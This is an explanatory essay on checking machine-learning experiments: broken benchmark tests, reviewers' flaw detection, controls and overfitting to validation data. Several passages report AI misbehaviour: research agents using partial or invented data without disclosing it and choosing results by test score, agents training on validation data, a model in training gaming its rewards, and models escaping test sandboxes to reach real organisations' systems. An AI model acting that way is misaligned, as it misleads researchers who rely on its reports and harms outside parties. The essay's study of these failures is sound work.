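In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem's tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one original repair fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

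Those 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect model would score 83.6 per cent, and a model at 80.9 per cent would have almost no room to improve. Nobody could tell this from the overall score, because nobody knew what a model of a given ability should score. The results for individual problems were more useful. A strong model may fail a problem repeatedly because it is hard or because it is broken, so the auditors could use repeated failures to choose which problems to review. With six engineers per problem, they needed 828 readings instead of 3,000 for the whole benchmark.

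Examining failures does not reveal tests that are too lenient, because a wrong repair that passes looks like a success. GPT-5.2 also had suspicious successes on 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions, which means parts of the benchmark had leaked into their training data.

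OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the total). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

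If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have passed more than about 70 per cent of the benchmark. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up roughly a tenth of the benchmark. Some faults make a task easier, such as tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 per cent.

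OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests. But anyone can check a fault like the unmentioned function name, and the company also reported evidence that leakage had inflated its own model's score.

### How many flaws reviewers find in a plan

Three engineers had examined each of the 82 faulty problems in 2024, so careful expert review can miss a lot. To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers need plans whose flaws they already know.

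*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiments from prominent machine learning papers and used a language model to add one flaw to each plan. A typical plan has about 1,050 words, and the change affects about 2 per cent of the text. Confounded comparisons were the most common flaw, at 20.5 per cent, while leakage accounted for 2.8 per cent. When Claude Opus 5 saw the original and flawed versions together, it chose the original in both orders 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

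But a reviewer normally sees only one version of a plan. When Opus 5 gave each plan a separate score for soundness, the original scored higher than the flawed version in 68.8 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If the scores of sound and flawed plans follow normal distributions with the same spread, a reviewer this accurate who wrongly faults one sound plan in five would find about 44 per cent of the flaws, close to the half that the colleague found in the earlier examples.

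This estimate is rough. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had found easy, and they estimate from human checks that about 14 per cent of the remaining pairs have no clear flaw. Both facts make the reviewer look worse than it is. But comparing two versions of the same plan is easier than applying one standard to many different plans, which makes the reviewer look better than it is.

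Models that chose the flawed plan had often identified the problem but accepted it as standard practice, or had taken a detailed description as a sign of rigour. Two models did better on difficult pairs when told that one plan had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. So a reviewer should probably ask about specific flaws, such as an under-tuned baseline, rather than whether the plan is sound.

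*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) used real weaknesses instead of planted ones. It extracted 1,099 plans from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, removed the results, and labelled each plan sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Because those reviewers had seen the results, twelve researchers also judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results. Twelve language models then reviewed the plans, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to reject any plan that was not clearly strong.

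The last two columns of the table apply Bayes' rule to the models' average results, assuming that three plans in ten are unsound.

| Who judged the plans, and the models' instructions | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Chance that a rejected plan is unsound | Chance that an approved plan is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers, ordinary | 26.0% | 8.2% | 58% | 26% |
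| Conference reviewers, strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 35% | 19% |
| Researchers without results, ordinary | 35.2% | 8.9% | 63% | 23% |
| Researchers without results, strict | 85.0% | 67.5% | 35% | 17% |

When the models are given ordinary instructions, their approval lowers the chance that a plan is unsound only from 30 per cent to about 25. With strict instructions, they reject most of the unsound plans, but also so many sound ones that a rejection is weak evidence that a plan is unsound. The models do notice obvious faults. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound plans so that the experiment clearly did not match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1, but it remained insensitive to subtler flaws.

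Missing information seems particularly hard to spot. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 33 flaws in short texts about climate policy. The model found 86 to 91 per cent of the flaws written into the text, but only 45 per cent of those created by deleting something. An untuned baseline is often a flaw of the second kind, because the plan doesn't mention tuning.

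Neither *Tampered ML* nor *SoundnessBench* measures how many flaws people find in plans. The best evidence on how well people find flaws comes from finished papers, which include the results. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors, about a third at best. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

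The evidence on AI reviewers of finished papers is mixed. Models from 2025 struggled to find the errors in SPOT, a collection of published papers that were later corrected or retracted because of those errors. But *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports that several models all identified the faulty division of the data in the gesture-recognition paper, though that is only one paper, with a well-known kind of flaw.

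An AI auditor can do much better if it can run tests. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 finished models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra could not see inside the models, but it could request predictions for any patients it chose, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed, mostly because the effects were real but small.

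That study also nearly had a flaw that would not have shown in its results. Before the first run, Liu and Yang reviewed their programs, noticed that some error messages showed the part of the code that added the planted flaw, and fixed the problem. Otherwise, the AI auditor could have found the answer in those messages, and a high success rate would have looked like skill.

### Controls

Instead of reviewing the design or simply running the experiment, the researcher can run a control. The researcher knows what result a sound design would give on the control, so τ is very small, and even a flaw that adds little to the score can stand out.

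One common control is to shuffle the labels. Suppose the spam-filter script starts by choosing the words that best distinguish spam from genuine mail, and by mistake it includes the 1,000 test messages in the count. This raises the score by one point, which she doesn't notice because she expected 81, give or take 3. She then assigns the "spam" and "genuine" labels to the messages at random and reruns the whole script. There is now nothing to learn, so a sound script should score about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The faulty script still picks words that happen to match the random labels in the test messages, so it might score 58, which is five standard deviations too high and reveals the flaw.

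The extra run costs 21 cents. Under the earlier assumptions (three designs in ten have a flaw, and a fifth of the flaws are silent), a control that catches only one silent flaw in ten is worth running if a false result would cost more than $35. Including the ten minutes the researcher might spend writing the control raises that threshold to about $3,340, above the threshold for the colleague's review. If she uses the same control for twenty experiments, the threshold falls to about $200.

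Shuffling the labels would not have caught the pizza leak. It breaks the connection between the labels and the column that reveals the answer, so the score drops to chance, as it would in a sound experiment. Shuffling also misses duplicate messages if each copy gets its own random label.

Another control is to compare a system with itself. The researcher can run the old order of messages through the new script and check that it scores the same as in the old one. If the doubled training adds 1.5 points, five runs of each script will show a difference of more than six standard deviations. If she does this routinely, she can catch the doubled training without having to suspect it first. Ebadian and colleagues used a similar control by showing each pair of plans in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66 per cent of the time in a single order but was right in both orders for only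 43 per cent of pairs, so its choice often depended on which plan came first.

A researcher can also build a case with a known answer. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) did this to test AI systems that carry out whole research projects. In some datasets, the researchers reversed 30 per cent of the test labels at random. Even a model that has learned the true rule perfectly will disagree with the reversed labels, so a legitimate score should not be much above 70 per cent. One run scored 71, and the researchers found from the code that the system had used only part of the data without reporting this in its paper. In another run, the system had made up its own dataset, but it scored 66, so the control did not reveal this.

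Known answers can also show how much of a result is luck. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models that had no planted flaws, and 11 per cent of them, about 66, held in later patients. Of randomly chosen relationships, 6 per cent held, so chance could account for about half of the 66.

Different silent flaws need different controls.

| Silent flaw | Possible control | What it can miss |
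|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Shuffle the labels | Answers already contained in the data |
| Untuned baseline | Compare the baseline's score with its best published score | Baselines nobody has tuned well |
| Confounded comparison | Run the old method through the new script | Differences that come with the new method, such as a larger model |
| Faulty test set | Submit answers known to be right or wrong | Faults that those answers don't trigger |
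| Code that departs from the plan | Run a small case worked out by hand | Code that the small case doesn't use |
| Metric that misses the question | None | |

A control can miss a flaw if its known answer is poorly chosen. In SWE-bench, the obvious control, submitting the original programmers' repair, is weak because the tests came with that repair. It passes even when the tests would reject every other correct solution. A better control would be to submit a second correct repair, written by someone who had not seen the first.

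Controls can't reveal that a metric measures the wrong thing, because the researcher scores them with the same metric. If she measures only accuracy, a spam filter that loses genuine mail will pass all of these checks. To catch the problem, someone has to read the plan and ask what the filter is for.

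## Checking results after the run

Most experiments never need a careful reading, because nobody uses their results. Karpathy's agent discarded about 680 of its 700 changes. In *TasteVal*, the best models proposed between 22 and 26 experiments per attempt and the best human attempts averaged about 49, but only one submission from each attempt counted. A colleague who reads every plan beforehand therefore spends most of his time on work that the researcher will discard. If he waits until the experiments have run, he can read only the ones she wants to use, with their scores and logs as well as their code.

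### High scores attract flaws

Flaws that inflate scores are more common among the experiments a researcher keeps than among the ones she ran. Suppose she tries 100 designs, and 10 have a silent flaw such as leakage. She keeps a design if its score passes a threshold. Half of the flawed designs pass because the flaw inflates their scores, but only 5 per cent of the sound ones do, because most new ideas don't help. On average, 5 flawed designs and 4.5 sound ones pass, so about 53 per cent of the designs she keeps are flawed, compared with 10 per cent of those she tried.

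Raising the threshold makes this worse. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that passes only 1 per cent of the sound designs still passes about 25 per cent of the flawed ones. She then has three or four winners, and about 73 per cent of them are flawed.

Reviewing all 100 designs at half an hour each takes 50 hours and costs $5,950, while checking only the 9.5 winners takes less than five hours and costs about $565. If the colleague finds half of the flaws either way, the full review finds five, but only 2.5 of those are in designs that would have passed, and the late check finds those too. He finds one flaw every ten hours in the full review and about one every two hours in the late check. He will probably find more than half of the flaws in the late check because he will have the logs.

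The full review does save the cost of running the five flawed designs he catches, but it is cheaper than the late check only if each run costs more than about $1,080. It can also rescue good ideas that failed because of a bug, which may include some of the five flawed designs that did not pass.

### Lucky winners

A sound design can also score highest by luck, like the best of the twenty equally good spam filters, and its lead over the mean grows with the number of attempts. If a researcher tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best will score on average about 2.5 standard deviations of noise above the mean, or 0.93 points for the spam filter. With 700 such changes, the lead is about 3.1 standard deviations, or 1.16 points.

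She can test for luck by running the winner again with five fresh seeds, which costs $1.04. If the change does nothing, the new average will be the old filter's 80.6, give or take 0.17. She has to leave the winning score out of this average, since she picked it for being high. Averaging it with four new scores would leave about 0.19 points of luck in the result.

Usually some of the changes do help a little. Suppose their real effects vary with a standard deviation *g* of 0.2 points, and the noise *s* is 0.37 as before. The top scorer of 100 changes will appear about 1.06 points better than the average change. On average, only *g*²/(*g*² + *s*²) of that lead is real, or 23 per cent, which is 0.24 points. The change with the largest real effect is about 0.5 points better than average, but it may have ranked fifth or tenth. Rerunning the top ten changes with five seeds each costs about $10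 and gives her a better chance of finding it.

She needs to know *s* to judge whether a lead is large enough to be interesting, which is why the strongest human experts in *TasteVal* measured seed noise before trying anything else. The experiment also tested one model that both designed the experiments and wrote the code, and it was slightly more likely than the pair of agents to pursue differences in the validation score that were only noise.

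Rerunning an experiment with new seeds averages out only the variation that depends on the seed. A one-point gain from duplicate messages appears on every rerun. After five runs of each filter, that gain is more than four standard deviations of the difference between their averages, so the reruns make a false result look more certain.

### Using the same data again and again

The validation messages also stay the same when the seed changes. A filter that sorts 81 per cent of all mail correctly will score 81 per cent on a random sample of 1,000 messages, give or take 1.2 points. A new version can therefore score higher because it happens to suit these messages, and it will keep scoring higher on them with any seed.

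The risk grows when the researcher uses each score to decide what to try next. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains this with machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on the same hidden data. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden data, and the next score is no longer a fair measurement. The team may keep rising on the public leaderboard without improving its model.

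An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose coin tosses decide which messages count as spam, so no filter can do better than 50 per cent on new messages. A researcher makes 100 filters that guess at random and scores each on the same 1,000 validation messages. The best will score about 54 per cent, but she can get a higher score by reversing every guess of the filters that scored below 50 per cent and letting all 100 vote on each message. After the reversals, the filters average about 51.3 per cent on the validation messages, and voting combines their small advantages into a score of about 60 per cent. The combined filter still scores 50 per cent on new messages.

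*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy called Thresholdout, a program that controls the researcher's access to the held-back data. She can use the training data freely. When she submits a model, the program compares its score on the training data with its score on the held-back data. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they are far apart, it returns a score with random noise added. Either way, she learns too little about individual held-back examples to fit her model to them. According to Hardt, the number of times she can safely use the held-back data grows roughly with the square of the number of examples in it, so twice as much data allows about four times as many uses.

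### Less damage than expected

Few researchers use anything like Thresholdout, and by 2019 they had been tuning models on the same two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets from the original sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of published models on them. Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

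The drop was too large to be chance, since a new test set of 10,000 photographs measures accuracy to within about one point. Either researchers had fitted their models to the old test photographs, or the new photographs were slightly harder. The newest models lost the least accuracy, but fitting should have made them lose the most, because their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. Each additional point on the old test set came with about 1.7 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest new photographs, they got almost exactly the original ImageNet scores.

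The old ImageNet scores usually showed which of two models was better, but the best model, which had scored 83 per cent, labelled only 72 per cent of new photographs correctly.

Part of the reason may be that the models researchers submit tend to make the same mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) argues. A hundred similar models give far fewer chances of a lucky fit to the test set than a hundred unrelated ones.

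### Agents that keep whatever scores best

An AI agent can try more changes in a weekend than a research group used to try in a year, so the experience with ImageNet may not carry over. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks, ranging from census data to image generation, and ran them for up to several hundred rounds on each. After every round, the only information the agent received about the validation data was its score. The researchers kept back a further set of examples to check whether the gains were real. On all eight tasks, the scores on the two sets stayed close throughout.

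They then reran the tasks and told the agent only whether each model had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well on the unseen examples, so they had not needed the exact scores. With yes-or-no answers, it is also possible to prove a limit on the damage. If an agent's feedback can take only *N* different forms, it can end up with at most *N* different models. With *n* validation examples, the probability that any of those models has a validation accuracy more than

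√[ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*)]

away from its true accuracy is at most δ. An agent that makes 50 attempts and improves seven times can reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million different sequences of answers. Bertran and colleagues divide a 5 per cent risk of error equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the limit is then 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. The actual differences they found on five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points.

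In a further experiment, the same agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. Many of them trained on those examples. The researchers examined 102 models that had set a new best validation score during these runs, and for 38 of them, that score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on unseen data.

Bertran and colleagues found a way to detect overfitting to the validation data without reading any code. One agent summarises the winning method in at most 128 tokens, and another rebuilds the model from that summary and the training data. A real improvement usually survives the rebuild, because a few words about model size and training settings are enough to describe it. Information about particular validation examples does not fit in the summary, so any gain that depends on it is lost. The test flagged all 38 overfitted models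 and 6 of the other 64.

This check would be convenient for a research group because it takes only one more run and a few words. However, the overfitting in this experiment was deliberately extreme, and the test can't detect leaks that are easy to describe. For example, "Use the name of the person who gave the pizza" is well under 128 tokens, and the rebuilt model would score just as well.

Agents also do worse when they have very little validation data. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language models whose instructions another model kept editing. The system kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 questions, where one extra correct answer adds 2.5 points. When one of the available edits was truly helpful, the system kept about three edits per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of them brought no improvement on 120 fresh questions. When no large improvement was available, it kept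 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of them were useless. The weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started.

This study has one independent, pseudonymous author and five runs per setting, and 120 questions are too few to label every edit correctly. But the result is consistent with the arithmetic of random sampling. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, its score will vary by about 8 points on a random set of 40 questions and by 0.7 points on a set of 5,000. Most of Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples.

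ZayxShawn's remedy is to test each edit with a running bet. The system tries the old and new instructions on the same questions and ignores any question where both versions give right answers or both give wrong ones. The stake starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 each time only the new version is right, and is halved each time only the old version is right. The system keeps the edit once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the edit is useless, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. In the runs with one helpful edit, this rule kept only that edit and needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations because it stopped as soon as the result was clear. The limit of 1 in 20 applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless edits could still produce up to five false improvements on average.

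Larger validation sets leave less of a fixed budget for trying new ideas. *RoboPhD* (2026) gave GEPA, a method that improves AI systems through repeated rewriting and selection, a budget of 1,500 evaluations. This was enough to try about seven candidates with 200 validation examples, or about 13 with 100. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons, which covered GEPA and an *autoresearch*-style agent. An agent may therefore do well to search with a small, noisy set, as long as someone measures the winner on different data. *MAGNET* (2026) recommends such a separate measurement for its own research program, which uses the same examples to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop.

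People can also overfit when choosing settings by hand or with a program. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, which found that this overfitting is common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the chosen settings were worse than the defaults.

### Four faults in two automated research systems

The agents in these studies mostly chose among models by validation score, as they should. Luo and colleagues studied systems that control the whole project, from the idea to the finished paper. They tested two that are freely available, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. The task was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task for the study, so it could not have been in the language models' training data.

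To test whether the systems favoured easy benchmarks, researchers had each one pick four datasets from a list of 20. Code names hid how difficult the datasets were, but the list gave the best score so far on each. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets, which made up 47 per cent of its choices, compared with 18 per cent when the researchers left the best scores off the list.

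In the reversed-label test described earlier, neither system looked at the test answers. But four of the 20 runs by The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97 and 100 per cent, when a legitimate method should not score much above 70 or 80. In those runs the system had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers did not always mention it.

The researchers tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 would report only the more flattering measure of accuracy. They defined two equally reasonable measures and arranged the test data so that one would look worse. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the better one. The order of the measures in the instructions mattered more. When one particular measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when it came second, the system usually reported both. The AI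 Scientist v2 often replaced both with its own measures.

Both systems use a language model to decide which of several experiments to take further. To check whether it chose by test score, the researchers gave it five experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data. In half of the trials, they swapped the test scores so that the best experiment had the worst score and the worst had the best. A system that ignores test scores would choose the same experiment either way.

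| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore use the test data to choose the best result, and The AI Scientist v2 relies heavily on that data. The finished paper reports the highest of several test scores, which a reader would mistake for a fair measurement.

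Luo and colleagues then tested how easily a checker could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify them. In one condition the model read only the finished paper, and in the other it also had the logs and code.

| Fault | Paper alone: faults found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: faults found | With logs and code: false alarms |
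|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51 per cent of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than chance, and 74 per cent with the logs and code. These figures may not apply elsewhere. The researchers added leakage and misused metrics by hand and altered the logs to match, because the two systems rarely or never produced those faults on their own. They also used only one model as the checker, and it dates from 2025.

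A false-alarm rate of 30 per cent would make this checker nearly useless on unselected experiments. If it examined all 100 designs from the earlier example after they had run, it would flag about 35, of which only 22 per cent would be flawed. Among the 9.5 winners, it would flag about five, of which 74 per cent would be flawed. The checker is equally good in both cases, but its warnings are right more often among the winners because half of them are flawed. If it had only a written report on each winner, its warnings would be right 54 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if it flagged winners at random.

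### What to keep for the checker

Checking results after the run can take little effort and be fairly accurate, but only if the logs exist. Before starting her script, the researcher has to decide what it will save.

| What to save | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The score of every run, including failures | Work out how large a lead luck would produce |
| The code and seed for each run | Repeat the run and compare the scores |
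| Lists of the training, validation and test examples | Search for duplicates and for people who appear in more than one list |
| The model's answer to every test example | Calculate a different metric, such as the number of genuine messages lost |
| A record of who or what saw each test score, and when | Find out whether test scores influenced the choice of winner |

These records take up little space for a small experiment like the spam filter. *TasteVal* requires the agent that writes the code to save the code, the settings and its reasoning with each submission, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result from the saved file alone. After each attempt, an AI auditor checks the transcripts and logs for broken rules, and the researchers confirm every case it reports.

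A researcher can recreate some missing records by running the winning version again, but that won't show how many other versions she tried. If she keeps a spam filter that leads by 0.9 points and deletes the other versions, a checker can't tell whether it was the best of five or the best of 100. Luck alone would give the best of five a lead of about 0.4 points, and the best of 100 the full 0.9.

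## What has to be settled before the run

When a check after the run finds a fault in a five-minute experiment, the researcher can usually fix it and rerun the experiment. But some losses are permanent. She can't predict a result she has already seen, get a first reaction from the same person twice, or undo damage to somebody else's computers. Such losses can be worth preventing even when the run costs 21 cents.

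### Saying in advance what would count

Suppose the researcher measures her new spam filter in four ways, and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing gain by luck. If the order of the messages helps, the measure she cares about most has an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If she chose that measure beforehand, a gain on it multiplies her odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and her confidence rises from 20 to 80 per cent. But if she would have accepted a gain on any of the four, luck alone would produce at least one 18.5 per cent of the time, assuming the measures vary independently. The ratio then falls to about 4.5, and the same gain should raise her confidence only to 53 per cent.

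When to stop matters in the same way. Suppose she compares the filters after every five new runs of each, and stops as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the filters don't actually differ, she would still find a difference 5 per cent of the time with a single comparison, and about 14 per cent of the time with up to five.

A checker with full logs can count the measures and comparisons. But the logs don't show what the experimenter would have accepted if the results had been different, unless she wrote that down before seeing them.

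Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan states the hypothesis, the main measure, the amount of data and the analysis. Nobody has to review it. In a Registered Report, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, a journal also sends the plan to reviewers before the data exist. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan.

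*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Ninety-six per cent of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

Authors choose the format, and those who doubt a hypothesis have good reason to pick one that guarantees publication. Many of the Registered Reports also repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the original result. But even among those that tested something new, only about half of the results were positive.

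If a share π of the hypotheses is true, and studies get positive results for 90 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones, the share of positive results should be 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π). For the Registered Reports, where 44 per cent of results are positive, this gives a π of about 46 per cent. No value of π gives the 96 per cent found in ordinary papers, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90 per cent of the results would be positive. The choice of format may help explain why the Registered Reports' figure is low, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary papers' figure is so high. Either many negative results stay unpublished, or authors adjust their hypotheses and analyses until the results are positive, and the comparison can't show which.

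In *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate papers from a set of 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. On a scale of differences from −4 to +4, the Registered Reports scored 0.46 higher on average. They scored 0.99 higher for the rigour of their methods and 0.66 higher for overall quality. Their lead in novelty and creativity was small enough to be chance, so there was no sign that early review had made the work duller.

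Some of the comparison papers came from the same authors as the Registered Reports, which partly addresses the objection about choice. But nobody randomly assigned projects to the two formats, so an author may have chosen Registered Reports for her best-planned project.

### A two-line prediction

Journal reviewers take weeks or months, which is too long for a five-minute run. The researcher can get some of the benefit of review by writing two lines in her notebook: "Short messages first will raise accuracy by at least half a point, averaged over five seeds of each filter. If the gain is under a quarter of a point, I'll drop the idea."

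Before the run, the researcher writes a note that fixes the measure, the number of runs, the result she expects and the result that would change her mind. The note also helps her notice flaws that show up in the result. If she has written that she expects a score of about 81, give or take 3, she will look for a leak when she sees a 91. Without the note, she may persuade herself that she expected something like it. After fifty such predictions, she can check how good her forecasts are.

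Two minutes of her time cost about $4, nineteen times as much as the run, so she wouldn't do this by hand for every run in a large search. An agent can write the same two lines for a fraction of a cent.

She can delete the note if the result embarrasses her, although saving it in the code's dated history makes that harder. The note also doesn't protect against most silent flaws, since a leak that raises the score will make her prediction come true.

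If she forgot to write a prediction, she can write one after exploring the data, then run both filters five more times and score them on messages she has not used before. That costs about $2 of computing, plus the new messages. Forgetting the prediction therefore does little harm when an experiment is cheap to repeat on fresh data, but it may be impossible to correct in a trial that takes three years and several hundred patients.

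### What somebody has to record or assign

Random assignment also can't be added later, as Fisher's field trials showed. Suppose a company offers its customers the new spam filter, and those who switch it on report ten missed spam messages a month, compared with fourteen for everyone else. The filter may be better, or the people who chose it may receive less spam. With a few lines of code beforehand, the company could have recorded everyone's spam for the previous month and compared the changes. It could also have chosen at random who got the filter, and then a difference larger than chance would be hard to explain in any other way.

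Saved copies can make an otherwise permanent loss temporary. During a long training run, researchers regularly save the model's internal numbers in a file called a checkpoint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the training tasks and continued. It lost three days of training.

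Records are less useful if the program under study can change them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for example in accounts that allow each record to be written only once. Someone has to set this up before the run, because transcripts copied to safe storage afterwards would include any changes already made.

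### People who can take part only once

A run can also use up something money can't easily replace, such as a participant's unfamiliarity with the task. Each human expert in *TasteVal* started a task without knowing which ideas would work, but learned this from the attempt and so couldn't repeat the task as a newcomer. If unclear instructions had spoiled an attempt, the researchers would have had to find another expert, at an average cost of $9,123. A $59.50 review with a 15 per cent chance of catching a flaw, as in the earlier examples, would save about $1,370 on average, even if it protected only one attempt.

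Sometimes participants can't be replaced. Suppose a rare disease affects only 40 people within reach of a clinic, and each can try a treatment for the first time only once. The clinic could test its procedures on two of them and keep 38 for the main trial. Leaving two people out increases the standard error by only 2.6 per cent, so the clinic can find out that a form is confusing or a device doesn't fit with little loss of precision. But a pilot with two people won't reveal that the main questionnaire measures the wrong symptom, so somebody has to read the plan to find that.

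### Harm outside the experiment

The losses described so far fall on the experiment or on people who rely on its conclusion. An experiment can also harm outsiders. The spam-filter script only reads stored messages, but testing the filter on live mail could delete a message a customer needed.

Let *h* be the chance that a run causes outside harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *s*₃ the share of it that a review prevents. Reviewing first is then cheaper when

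***r* + (1 − *p*)*fa* < *p*[*v* *s*₁(*c* + *d*) + (1 − *v*)*s*₂*L*] + *s*₃*hH*.**

The new term is outside the brackets because an experiment can do damage even when its design is sound and its conclusion correct. It does not depend on the cost of the run. With *h* = 1/5,000, *H* = $1 million and *s*₃ = 0.5, the term is $100, which justifies a $59.50 review of a 21-cent run even if the review achieves nothing else. The review breaks even when *hH* is $119, so a 1 in 8,400 chance of a million-dollar accident is enough to justify it, as is a 1.2 per cent chance of a $10,000 one.

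*H* has to include losses the researcher will never pay for. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi discusses a complaint by Sean Heelan, who thinks AI companies should train models by trial and error only if they can guarantee that this won't interfere with other people's systems. Zvi would accept some expected damage if the company could afford to pay for it and did. He thinks the case is very different if the damage has no upper limit. The formula is also not useful in that case, because nobody can put a figure on *H*.

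### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, which test a model's skill by asking it to break into fictional computer systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations in total. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the evaluations.

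The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that the company had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The first search also missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

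These searches were enormous post-run checks, and they eventually found the incidents, but by then the intrusions were months old. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

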